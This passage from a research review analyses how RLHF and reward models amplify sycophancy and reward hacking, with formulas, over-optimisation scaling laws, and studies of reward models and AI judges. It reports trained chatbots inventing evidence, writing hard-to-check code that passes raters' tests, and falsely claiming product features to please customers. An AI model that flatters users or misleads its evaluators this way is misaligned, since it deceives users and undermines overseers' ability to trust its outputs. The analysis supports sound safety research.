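That case is less typical than the headline figure suggests. Only 42 of the 200 explanations drew on the swapped answer, while 69 matched the answer the person had chosen and 71 were too vague to assign to either. Many participants may have remembered their reasons without realising that the text had changed. The 91 per cent figure is also not an error rate for preference labels, since nobody swaps the answers after the click in ordinary rating work. The experiment suggests that many raters have weak preferences, but Wu did not vary how long they had to form them.

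Wu also measured what unreliable labels do to a reward model. He randomly reversed between 10 and 50 per cent of the labels in Anthropic's 160,800 training pairs and trained reward models of two sizes on the altered data. He tested the models on 8,552 pairs with the original labels. The usual measure is accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score. Wu also recorded the margin, the average amount by which the preferred answer's score exceeds the other's.

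In the smaller model, accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10 per cent of the labels were wrong, and by 4.5 points at 30 per cent. The margin halved when about 16 per cent of the labels were wrong in the smaller model, and about 33 per cent in the larger one. Random error should produce this pattern, because it shrinks score differences but mostly keeps their sign. Accuracy depends only on the sign, so a developer who watches accuracy alone could miss a large loss of signal.

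Errors did more harm on close calls. Wu again reversed 30 per cent of the labels, this time on the pairs with the smallest margins. The smaller model's preferences then differed from those of a model trained on the original labels in 40 per cent of test pairs. The figure was 23 per cent when he reversed the labels with the largest margins, and about 20 per cent when he picked labels at random. If raters err mostly on pairs that are hard to tell apart, an estimate that assumes random errors understates the damage.

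Wu also used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts. He judged the picks with the reward model trained on the original labels, so the test measures agreement with that model, not directly with people. The model trained with half its labels reversed picked answers no better than random ones, yet it scored its picks higher the more answers it had to choose from.

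### The same biases in AI judges

An AI judge can be swayed by appearances even though it does not get tired or bored. In a third experiment, Wu asked fifteen language models to compare 200 pairs of answers, then calmly told each model that it had preferred the answer it had rejected. Nine models accepted this false report at most 1.5 per cent of the time, while the other six accepted it 4 to 33 per cent of the time.

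The models could often catch the error by rereading their own explanations. When Wu had them give only a choice, four models accepted the false report significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still caught nearly every error. Open disagreement had a stronger effect. When the experimenter reported the choice correctly but called the other answer much better and asked the model to reconsider, the typical model gave way 91 per cent of the time. None of the fifteen models is among the strongest of late 2026, which may resist better.

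Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, compared AI judges and reward models on the same biases. They started with pairs of answers that people had labelled. For features of style, such as a confident tone, false authority or attractive formatting, they rewrote the worse answer to add the feature and the better one to remove it. They then counted how many of each model's originally correct choices became wrong. They ran nine of the twelve tests on reward models, since the rest involved features such as the order of the answers, which do not apply when a model scores each answer alone.

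| Judge | Type | Accuracy before the change | Correct choices that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General AI model | 83.9% | 10.2% |
| o4-mini | General AI model | 83.8% | 12.3% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | General AI model | 69.1% | 35.2% |
| Prometheus 7B | AI model trained to judge | 66.1% | 42.4% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 Llama 8B | Reward model | 83.0% | 11.4% |
| Allen Institute Llama 8B | Reward model | 83.1% | 23.3% |

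The last two rows show again that accuracy is a poor measure of how easily a model is misled. Both reward models were right about equally often on the original pairs, but the Allen Institute's model was misled twice as often. The more capable general models did better, though formatting still overturned 22.1 per cent of Claude's correct choices and length overturned 30.5 per cent of o4-mini's.

Some of these changes reflected inconsistency rather than bias. Claude switched from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, so the net shift towards the worse answer was small. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched from right to wrong 1,087 times and from wrong to right only 118 times.

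AI judges' preferences differ from people's in some ways. On the matched pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues, AI judges chose the more flattering version about 75 to 85 per cent of the time, while people chose it about half the time. GPT-4 also favours answers with emojis and links, but Zhang and colleagues found that human voters do not. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) cites earlier work in which AI judges marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, but people did not. Replacing raters with an AI judge can therefore strengthen some biases and add new ones. Research cited in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that fake references and rich formatting sway both AI judges and people.

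### Where the biased labels came from

Many of the labels used to train reward models did not come from human raters, so hurried rating may not explain all of the models' biases. The four reward models that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested learned from the Skywork collection of about 80,000 pairs. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), people labelled the 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2, while language models generated the collection's four Magpie datasets entirely. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the preference for lists in this data as human, but it may partly be the preference of other AI systems. Three of the five models that Fein and colleagues studied learned from labels that the title of *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) attributes to "Human-AI Synergy".

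A bias can also arise when the labels contain no preference. Wu reversed half the labels at random, which removed any preference for one kind of answer, but the smaller reward model's scores still correlated with length (rank correlation 0.39). Newer models' bias against long answers suggests another source, the developers' choice of data.

The raters in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* spent a few minutes on each pair, had to write down their reasons, and usually preferred the shorter answer, unlike the crowdworkers and chatbot users whose ratings rose with length. The extra time may not explain the difference, because these raters were comparing answers that GPT-4o had padded or trimmed without changing the content, whereas a longer answer in ordinary use often contains more information. None of these studies isolated the effect of time, which would require researchers to assign raters at random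 to short or long time limits, give them the same pairs, and train a separate reward model on each group's labels.

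## How training enlarges a small bias

A user asks a chatbot whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise, and says they think it can. It can't. Suppose the chatbot agrees with the user in 30 per cent of its answers and corrects the mistake in the rest, and that raters shown one answer of each kind choose the agreeing one 60 per cent of the time. A chatbot that copied the raters' split would agree 60 per cent of the time, but RLHF can raise that rate much higher. Shapira and colleagues, whose test prompts include this question, worked out how much higher and under what conditions.

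### Reweighting the starting model

RLHF maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another brings no further gain. This is true only if training has changed every answer's probability according to the exponential of its score:

trained probability of y = starting probability of y × exp(β × r(y)) / Z

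Here r(y) is the score of answer y. Z is the average of exp(β × r) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. In Shapira and colleagues' convention, a larger β means stronger optimisation.

For the muscle question, assume that all agreeing answers have the same score and all correcting answers share another. The 60–40 preference gives a gap of ln 1.5, or 0.41, between the two. The formula then reduces to

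trained odds of agreement = starting odds × exp(β × gap) = starting odds × 1.5^β

Each unit of β therefore multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5. The table shows the result for the example chatbot and for one that initially agrees only 1 per cent of the time.

| β | Agreement, starting from 30% | Agreement, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39% | 1.5% |
| 5 | 76% | 7% |
| 10 | 96% | 37% |

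At β = 10, the first chatbot tells 96 users in 100 that muscle turns into fat, although 40 raters in 100 preferred the correction. The reward model's score gap of 0.41 fits the votes exactly, so the exaggeration does not come from an error in the reward model. The values of β are illustrative. The effect of a given β depends on the scale of the scores, and real training only approximates the formula.

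### The covariance result and the mean reward gap

Scores usually vary among agreeing answers and among correcting ones, so Shapira and colleagues prove a more general result. Let g be 1 if an answer has some feature, such as agreeing with a false belief, and 0 if it does not. Then

change in the share of answers with the feature = Cov(g, exp(β × r)) / Z

The covariance is over the starting model's answers, and it is positive if answers with the feature tend to get larger weights. To prove the result, we start with the share of answers that have the feature after training, which is the average of g × exp(β × r), divided by Z. Subtracting the original share, the average of g, leaves the covariance divided by Z. The proof doesn't depend on the feature being agreement, so the result also applies to length, bold headings or a confident tone.

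For a feature that an answer either has or lacks, the formula becomes

change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share of agreeing answers, m₁ is the average of exp(β × r) among them, and m₀ is the same average among correcting answers. In the example, with the correction's score set to 0 and β to 1, this gives 0.30 × 0.70 × (1.5 − 1) / 1.15, or 0.09, which is the rise from 30 to 39 per cent.

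When optimisation is weak (small β), exp(β × r) is close to 1 + β × r, and agreement changes by roughly β × p(1 − p) times the mean reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers. Whether agreement rises or falls then depends only on which kind of answer has the higher mean reward.

The factor p(1 − p) explains why a model that is sure of its answer barely changes. It is 0.21 for a model that agrees 30 per cent of the time and about 0.01 for one that agrees 1 per cent of the time. Shapira and colleagues say that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. The table suggests a weaker conclusion, since the second chatbot hardly changes at β = 1 but agrees in more than a third of its answers at β = 10. Confidence protects a model against moderate pressure, but stronger pressure can still increase even a small chance of agreeing.

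Strong optimisation can also reverse the direction of the change, because the exponential gives rare, very high scores a huge weight. Suppose that every agreeing answer scores 1, while 99 per cent of correcting answers score 0 and the remaining 1 per cent score 3. Agreeing answers then score 0.97 higher on average. If they start as 30 per cent of all answers, their share rises to 49 per cent at β = 1. It then falls to 39 per cent at β = 2 and below 10 per cent at β = 3, as the few corrections that score 3 gain weight.

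The same arithmetic can also make a chatbot less truthful. If the two groups swap scores, agreement first falls to 16 per cent at β = 1 and then climbs to 64 per cent at β = 3. A developer who checks only average scores would see that the reward model favours correction, but could still end up with a chatbot that agrees most of the time.

### Which comparisons create the gap

The mean reward gap comes from raters' choices between an agreeing answer and a correcting one. Choices between two agreeing answers, or between two correcting ones, cannot tell the reward model how the two groups compare. Shapira and colleagues therefore average the log-odds of raters' choices over the mixed pairs:

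B = average of ln(P / (1 − P))

P is the probability that raters prefer the agreeing answer in a pair. If the Bradley-Terry model fits raters' preferences exactly, B equals the mean reward gap, so a positive B means the reward favours agreement on average.

A reward model can give agreeing answers a lower score on average even if they win most comparisons with corrections. Suppose that nine-tenths of agreeing answers beat corrections 60 per cent of the time, and that the other tenth contain something alarming and win only 1 per cent of the time. Agreement wins 54 per cent of all mixed comparisons, but B is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, because the rare, lopsided defeats outweigh the many narrow wins.

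Real preferences may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, which needs a single consistent score for each answer. Shapira and colleagues construct a set of four answers for which B is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward model has a mean gap of −0.07. They also prove a limit on how much such a misfit can matter:

mean reward gap ≥ B − ε / (δ(1 − δ))

Here ε is the reward model's average error in predicting choices on mixed pairs, and all true and predicted probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. If those limits are 10 and 90 per cent and B is 0.41, the gap must favour agreement when the average error is below about 3.6 percentage points.

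The mathematics does not explain why raters would prefer agreement. Shapira and colleagues suggest that an agreeing answer may seem kinder, or that the rater may share the user's mistake. They conjecture that shared mistakes are more common when people rate answers to their own prompts.

### Agreeing and correcting answers compared

To find out how often reward models favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues used questions from public tests of knowledge and common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the chatbot's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers told a language model to write 64 answers that supported the user and 64 that put accuracy first. To score the answers, they chose three public reward models trained on human comparisons rather than AI feedback. The models had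 about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

Agreeing answers had a higher average score than corrections on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of prompts, so these reward models did not generally score flattery above truth. That share was similar for all three models, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

Some of the measured gap may reflect style. An instruction to support the user can make an answer more encouraging or less hesitant, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Fein and colleagues had earlier found that reward models give hedged answers lower scores even when the answers are correct. Some prompts also contain no factual mistake to correct. In one, the user guesses that the chatbot's favourite colour is blue. The 30 to 40 per cent figure is therefore an estimate for these reward models and prompts, not a rate for chatbots in use.

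### Choosing the best of several answers

A developer can use a reward model without training the chatbot any further. In best-of-N selection, the chatbot writes N answers to a prompt and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. A larger N means stronger optimisation pressure.

In the muscle example, the user gets a correction only if all N answers are corrections, so the chance of agreement is 1 − 0.7^N. This is 51 per cent for two answers, 76 per cent for four and 94 per cent for eight. Picking the best of four thus has about the same effect as training at β = 5. Best-of-N selection uses only the order of the scores, so here a gap of 0.01 would do as much damage as one of 0.41. When scores within each group vary and the groups overlap, the size of the gap matters again. The general formula resembles the one for training:

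change in the share = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the proportion of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. If answers with a feature are common among the very highest scorers, selection makes the feature more common.

Shapira and colleagues used best-of-N selection to test whether the sign of the reward gap predicts if a chatbot will agree more or less often. They divided the prompts by the sign of the gap, then had a different language model answer them without instructions to agree or correct. As N increased, agreement became more common on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and less common on prompts where it favoured correction.

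Some match was to be expected, because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the answers. But it was not guaranteed, because the gap came from answers that another model was instructed to write, and an average gap does not determine what happens among the highest scores. The test supports the theory's prediction about direction, but does not test the exact percentages that the formula gives for a particular β.

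### Evidence from training runs

Shapira and colleagues also found that a chatbot trained with reinforcement learning agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version from before that training. This fits the theory, but both versions are existing open models, and the comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward gaps they measured.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked how agreement changed during training. They used an AI judge instead of human labels, and trained a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, with 40 sets of grading criteria. Half of these emphasised a value such as supportiveness, empathy or social harmony, and the other half emphasised its opposite. The researchers never mentioned sycophancy when they had a language model write the criteria, but some of the criteria rewarded it. Those for social harmony, for example, favoured answers that avoid "contentious corrections even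 when the user is factually wrong".

After 10 training steps, the models trained to emphasise the values agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than their counterparts. The difference grew to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, and by the end it went in the same direction for all 20 values. One would expect this gradual growth if training repeatedly acts on a small reward gap. The total effect was modest, an increase from 36.9 to 39.9 per cent, even though the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. For 20 values picked at random, the differences went in both directions.

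Some sycophancy is present before preference training. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) followed five families of open models from the base model, which is not trained on human ratings, to the released version. They gave the models multiple-choice questions preceded by a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model shifted towards the named option, and shifted more when the opinion was attributed to a professor than to an unreliable stranger.

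Yao and colleagues also let the models answer first and then had the user object without giving a reason. The three base models they could test this way mostly kept their correct answers. Every model with further training gave up correct answers more often than its base model did. The behaviour was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In the Tülu 3 family, it was strongest at that stage, and preference training then reduced it. In the OLMo 2 family, it grew at each stage. Preference training can therefore strengthen or weaken this behaviour, as the covariance formula allows.

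The later training stages also made the models more confident in their answers. This made them less likely to switch to a user's wrong suggestion on a single question, even though the suggestion shifted their probabilities at least as much as before. Confidence helped less in conversation. When the user replied by naming a wrong option, the trained OLMo 2 models abandoned even the correct answers they had been most confident in. So a low rate of changed answers on single questions does not show that a chatbot will keep its correct answers in a discussion. The main tests used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and looked only at the letter the model chose, so models that reason at length may behave differently.

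### A penalty for agreement

If training enlarges the gap, developers could subtract something from the scores of agreeing answers to stop it. Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest correction that prevents agreement with a false belief from rising above its starting level. With a penalty λ on every agreeing answer, the odds after training are

trained odds = starting odds × (m₁ / m₀) × exp(−β × λ)

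The odds stay where they started if the last two factors cancel, which gives

λ = (1 / β) × ln(m₁ / m₀)

If m₁ is smaller than m₀, training already reduces agreement and the penalty λ is zero. In the muscle example, λ is 0.41 at every β, so the penalty removes the gap. When scores vary within the groups, the right penalty changes with β.

This penalty produces the model closest, in KL divergence, to the ordinary RLHF result among all models that agree no more than the starting model does. The penalty changes only the balance between agreement and correction. If ordinary training would make a clear correction twice as likely as a muddled one, training with the penalty would too.

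The guarantee is limited, because the chatbot in the example would still agree with the false belief 30 per cent of the time. A separate λ for each prompt would also take too much computation and might not carry over to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore propose a single penalty for all prompts that contain a false belief. This keeps the average rate of agreement from rising, but the rate can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

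A larger practical difficulty is that the penalty requires a reliable detector of agreement. An answer can support a belief by implication or by leaving out the evidence against it, and a detector may classify such an answer as neutral. A chatbot trained against the detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses. The developer must also know which users are wrong, because the penalty should not apply when the user is right. Fein and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to remove sycophancy from reward models.

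Shapira and colleagues did not train a chatbot with their penalty, so its benefits and drawbacks remain untested. In related work they cite, *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) looked for signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal numbers and subtracted a penalty from its scores based on those signs. Selecting answers with the corrected scores reduced sycophancy in several open models. This shows that a penalty can reduce the behaviour it targets, but not that the smallest penalty preserves more of the chatbot's other abilities than a cruder one would.

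How often a chatbot agrees may also be too simple a target. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) requires a chatbot's answer to stay the same when someone merely claims authority and to change when the evidence in the prompt changes. A model could meet the first requirement by ignoring everything the user supplies, including good evidence, so the paper's reward has separate terms for the two failures.

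### Over-optimisation

The theory so far assumes a reward model that has learned raters' preferences perfectly. Real reward models also make mistakes of their own, and strong optimisation produces answers that score well because of those mistakes. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect at OpenAI in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human raters to avoid the cost of human labels. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models were trained on those labels.

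The researchers then optimised a chatbot's answers against a small reward model and scored them with the large one. Both scores rose at first, but beyond a certain point the small model's score kept rising while the large model's fell. This is over-optimisation, a case of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Gao and colleagues found that simple curves describe the large model's score. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, then

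best-of-N selection: score = d(a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: score = d(a − b × ln d)

The constants a and b depend on the reward model and the method. For best-of-N selection, the true score peaks at d = a / (2b) and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. The researchers chose this curve from results for N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results for N up to 60,000.

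Larger reward models and more labels led to better true scores, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. The KL penalty made training stop sooner but did not improve the true score that the chatbot reached at a given distance from the starting model. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

Dropping the separate reward model does not avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train the chatbot directly on preference labels, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The curve that describes over-optimisation in reinforcement learning also fitted these results. Correcting for answer length did not stop the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

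Gao and colleagues could not give a clean rule for the effect of more labels. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their model, the greatest possible improvement grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Once K exceeds about ln M, further optimisation brings no benefit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors. Collecting more labels makes stronger optimisation worthwhile, but with sharply diminishing returns. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, 500 times as many, increases √ln M by only about 40 per cent.

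They tested the rule by using a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of the raters and training smaller reward models on its labels. They used both best-of-N selection and the exponential reweighting that Shapira and colleagues analyse. The square-root rule explained between 95 and 99 per cent of the variation in the best true score, far more than a rule in which improvement is proportional to M. For the smallest reward model, they could not distinguish the square-root rule from one based on ln M without the square root. The pattern also held when they added random noise that changed about a third of the labels.

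Neither set of experiments could include a bias shared by human raters, because both treated the large reward model's scores as correct. Gao and colleagues call this the main limitation of their work and give the example of a robotic hand that was trained on human feedback and learned only to look as if it were grasping a ball. A reward model that predicted those raters' judgments perfectly would still have rewarded this behavior.

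## Whether approval rises without accuracy

Testing whether RLHF teaches a chatbot to fool its raters requires human judgments of its answers and an independent way to tell which answers are right. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used both to compare models before and after reinforcement learning. People approved the trained models' answers more often, although hardly any more of those answers were correct. The paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. At the same conference a year later, critics argued that faults in the training set-up may explain much of the result.

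### Reading and programming tests

Each question in the reading task concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and had two possible answers. The model had to choose one and argue for it. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, had determined the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program for each problem. Problems came with an average of 34 tests, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all the tests for its problem.

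Wen and colleagues used open models with about 7 billion parameters, Llama 2 for reading and DeepSeek-Coder for programming. They fine-tuned each model to imitate good answers, then trained it further with reinforcement learning. They ran the reading experiment with two reward models, one trained on 8,525 human judgements of answers with supporting arguments and the other on 38,716 Chatbot Arena votes.

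For programming, the researchers had too few human judgements to train a reward model. In a pilot study, raters had usually checked a program by writing two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This crude reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, compared with 0.49 for correctness, measured as passing every test. The correlation between raters was 0.63.

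The people who judged the finished models had more reason to be careful than most chatbot users. For the reading test, the researchers tried out 45 candidates and hired 35 native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students. To judge the programs, they tried out 20 candidates and kept ten students of computer science or electronic engineering. They dropped candidates who were careless, cheated or simply agreed with the model.

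Raters in the reading test could consult the passage and had three minutes for each answer. Raters in the programming test had ten minutes and could write and run their own tests. Raters earned $3 instead of $1.50 for a correct verdict in the reading test, and up to $9 in the programming test. They did not know which model had written an answer, and none saw the same question twice.

Raters stated how confident they were that an answer was correct, in steps of 25 per cent, and anything above 50 per cent counted as approval. The table gives the results for 250 questions per task. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that raters approved, and here it covers only questions that both the earlier and the trained model got wrong.

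| Source of the training reward | Change in approval | Raters' verdicts that were wrong, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of argued answers (reading) | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Chatbot Arena votes (reading) | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Two simple tests (programming) | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

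Correctness barely rose in any of the three conditions. When the reward came from judgements of argued answers, raters of the trained model were wrong more than half the time. They may also have become worse at recognising correct answers. If about half the answers were wrong, accepting 24 more of every 100 wrong answers would by itself have raised overall approval by 12 percentage points, but approval rose by only 6. This estimate is rough because the false positive rates exclude questions that only one of the models got wrong.

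Between 71 and 90 per cent of raters, depending on the condition, made more mistakes with the trained model, so a few gullible raters cannot explain the change. The evidence is weakest for programming, which had only ten raters and a result that was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Raters did not make less effort either. They used the full three minutes on both reading models and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, an average of 558 seconds compared with 540.

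### What made the wrong answers convincing

The reading model invented evidence both before and after reinforcement learning. Beforehand, the inventions were sometimes irrelevant or made no sense, and an argument might begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. Afterward, the model argued more consistently, and raters found its inventions more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up figures for the benefit to the British and American economies, and a rater gave those figures as a reason for agreeing.

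The trained model's wrong programs could pass all of the three to five tests a rater wrote, whereas the earlier model's wrong programs typically failed the first one. In one example, the earlier model's program passed 58.3 per cent of the official tests and the trained model's passed only 26.8 per cent. But the earlier program had a separate, clearly named function where the error was easy to find. The trained model's program used hard-to-follow nested loops, so the rater relied on tests, and the program passed all the ones the rater tried.

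Wen and colleagues also tried to detect wrong programs from the model's internal activity. The method had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing on the RLHF model.

To check whether the flawed reward was to blame, the researchers trained the same models with correctness itself as the reward and had people judge their answers to 160 of the 250 questions. The false positive rate rose much less than with the other rewards. More of the answers were correct, but approval rose only slightly in one task and fell in the other. The reading model had learned to pick better answers without learning to explain them, so raters often said they were unsure.

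### What the time limits show

The three-minute and ten-minute limits applied to the people who judged the finished models, not to the ratings used in training. The people who judged answers backed by arguments for the first reading reward model had no time limit. Visitors to Chatbot Arena take as long as they like, although Wen and colleagues suggest they may spend only about a minute. The programming reward came from two automatic tests and involved no raters.

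The false positive rate rose by 24.1 points with the untimed judgements and by 23.5 points with the Chatbot Arena votes. The study did not compare quick training labels with slow ones, and the two sets of labels also differed in subject, size and format, so the similar increases do not rule out an effect of rating time.

The time limits help explain how people missed the errors. A passage of 5,000 tokens has well over 3,000 words, which most adults would need more than ten minutes to read. In three minutes, a rater could only search it for lines that seemed relevant, guided by the model's argument. Someone with half an hour might have caught more mistakes, but the researchers did not vary the time limit. They list this as a limitation, along with asking raters only whether an answer was correct.

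### Faults in the training set-up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) concluded from the code that major bugs had made the training unrealistic. They had planned to build on the experiment, but noticed that each of their trained reading models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 per cent of the time. The starting model already chose B for 88.5 per cent of questions.

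Chandna and colleagues suspected that missing text was the cause. They found that the software cut each passage to about 480 tokens, roughly a tenth of its average length, before the model received it. They used GPT-4o to compare the full and shortened passages, and it classified 86 to 88 per cent of the shortened ones as no longer containing enough information to settle the question. The reward models never received the passage. They could score how convincing an argument sounded but could not check it against the source, so a model trained under these conditions can do little to raise its score except argue more convincingly.

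In the programming experiment, the software cut short about a third of the problem descriptions and limited each program to 384 tokens. The critics think the limit may have favoured dense code, which is harder for people to read. They did not retrain the programming models to test this, and they said they would be somewhat surprised if these faults accounted for most of the effect in that experiment.

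They reran one of the three training experiments, the reading test with the general reward model. Using the original code, they reproduced the original pattern, with the reward rising while correctness slipped. They then gave the full passage to both the chatbot and the reward model, replacing Llama 2 with Llama 3.1 to handle the longer texts. They also had the model reason before answering and rewrote the reward model's instructions. Correctness now rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas it had fallen from about 52 to about 50 in the original experiment.

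The critics also ran a test with the new model and instructions but withheld the passages again. Correctness stayed close to chance, so access to the full text explains most of the gain. But correctness did not fall as the reward rose, even though both passage faults were back. Changing the model or the instructions must therefore have been enough to remove that pattern. This result does not support the critics' claim that the pattern was "entirely due to" the two passage faults.

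Chandna and colleagues call their evidence partial. They did not repeat the human evaluation or retrain with the other reading reward model. Nobody appears to have tested whether people would accept more wrong answers from models trained with the corrected set-up.

According to the critics, Wen's team replied that they withheld the information by design, since people who check answers in practice have limited information too. The first author added that judges in the earlier study, which supplied the untimed judgements, had not seen the whole passage either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in deciding whether an argument was right, and that the paper never mentions withholding the passage.

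The critics agree that training on human approval rewards misleading answers. They say this is "clearly true both in theory" and in products that companies have trained on user feedback. But they object that the experiment shows little about how strong the effect is in a sound training pipeline that uses paid raters.

People did accept more wrong answers after the models were trained, and the faults in the code do not alter their verdicts. But the criticism limits what those verdicts can support, because the reading models had learned from a reward computed without any means of checking answers. Such a reward corresponds to labels from raters who never check. The rises of 18 to 24 points therefore describe an extreme case and should not serve as estimates for commercial chatbots.

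### Satisfied customers and bad purchases

A simulated shop allows a cleaner comparison of approval and usefulness. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained small Llama models to advise customers on products such as televisions and laptops. The chatbot could see a table of each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer. It talked to the chatbot, decided what to buy and chose which of two conversations had been better. Training used 10,000 of these comparisons as preference labels.

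The researchers measured the customer's satisfaction on a five-point scale and the real value of the purchase separately:

value = lowest price of a suitable product / price paid, if the purchase meets the customer's requirement

value = 0, if the customer buys nothing

value = −1, if the purchase does not meet the requirement

Suppose a customer wants an 8K television and the cheapest one costs $900. Buying an 8K set for $1,200 has a value of 0.75, while buying a 4K set because the chatbot wrongly described it as 8K has a value of −1.

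When the simulated customer gave feedback right after the conversation, satisfaction rose throughout training while the value of the purchases fell. In the main experiment, the average value ended below zero, so the average customer would have been better off buying nothing. The trained chatbot claimed products had features they lacked.

In a second version, the simulated customer learned whether the purchase met the requirement before choosing the better conversation. Satisfaction and value then rose together. Because the two versions differed in what the customer knew when giving feedback, comparing them comes closer than the reading test to showing how uninformed labels affect a chatbot. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback also did worse outside shopping. On general tests of truthfulness and fabrication, it scored below both the model it started from and the chatbot trained on later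 feedback.

An AI model gave all the training feedback, so the experiment cannot show how many human customers would have made the same mistakes. Liang and colleagues did test the finished chatbots on people in an online study. Participants who used the chatbot trained on later feedback made better purchases and were more satisfied.

Much the same team examined the false claims more closely in *Machine Bullshit* (2025), using the chatbots they had trained on immediate feedback. In 1,200 shopping scenarios, they changed what the chatbot knew about the feature the customer wanted. The table shows how often Llama 3 8B claimed that the product had the feature.

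| Information given to the chatbot | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| The product has the feature | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| The feature is not specified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| The product lacks the feature | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Across all three cases, the share of replies that matched the chatbot's information, including admissions that it did not know, fell from about 71 to 44 per cent. Accuracy did improve when the product had the feature, so a developer who tested only such products would conclude that RLHF had made the chatbot more reliable.

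The chatbot could still tell the cases apart to some extent. The researchers estimated its beliefs from the probabilities it gave to the answers in a multiple-choice question. Its claims had drifted away from these estimates, and the estimates had worsened less than the claims had. Training had mainly changed what the chatbot told customers. The scenarios favoured this change because each concerned the cheapest product on offer, where a false assurance would please the customer most.

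### People's opinions and preferences

Conversations with people show a similar pattern, although the evidence concerns persuasion. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared chatbots that had extra training in changing people's political views with chatbots that did not. Some of this training used a reward model. Where the training made a chatbot more persuasive, it also made the replies denser with information and tended to make them less accurate.

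Still, 81 per cent of claims across all studies and models counted as accurate. Training was also not the only cause of errors, since instructing a chatbot to persuade by supplying information lowered its accuracy too, most of all in the most persuasive models. Persuading someone is also different from winning their approval, because a reader can like an answer without changing their mind.

Gains in approval can last. *PRISM-X* (2026) invited participants in the PRISM dataset to try new models two years after they had supplied the original ratings. The participants consistently preferred models trained on those ratings to the untuned model and to one given only personalised instructions. However, their rankings did not always agree with their scores, and their behaviour differed from both. The paper describes preference judgements as "cheap" and recommends tests in which a choice has real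 consequences.

Accuracy and approval can also rise together, as they did with InstructGPT. When a task supplied a text, its raters could check the answer against it, which the reward model in the original reading experiment could not do. Accuracy also improved in the corrected reading experiment and in the shop with later feedback, once the source of the reward had the relevant facts.

Some of a chatbot's inaccuracy comes from stages of training other than preference training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked several kinds of sycophancy in open models, including giving up correct answers to mathematics and medical questions. Supervised fine-tuning generally caused the largest increase, while preference training added little or nothing. On one measure, preference training did not change sycophancy in SmolLM3 but raised it in Tülu 3 by 7.2 percentage points, mainly on philosophical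 topics. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, preference training reduced sycophancy in Tülu 3, so its effect depends on the kind of agreement tested.

Researchers who compare an untrained model with a finished chatbot may attribute changes to preference labels that supervised fine-tuning actually caused. Wen and colleagues avoided this problem because their starting models had already been through supervised fine-tuning, so their experiment, whatever its other faults, measured a change that happened during reinforcement learning.

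## Ratings from users of live chatbots

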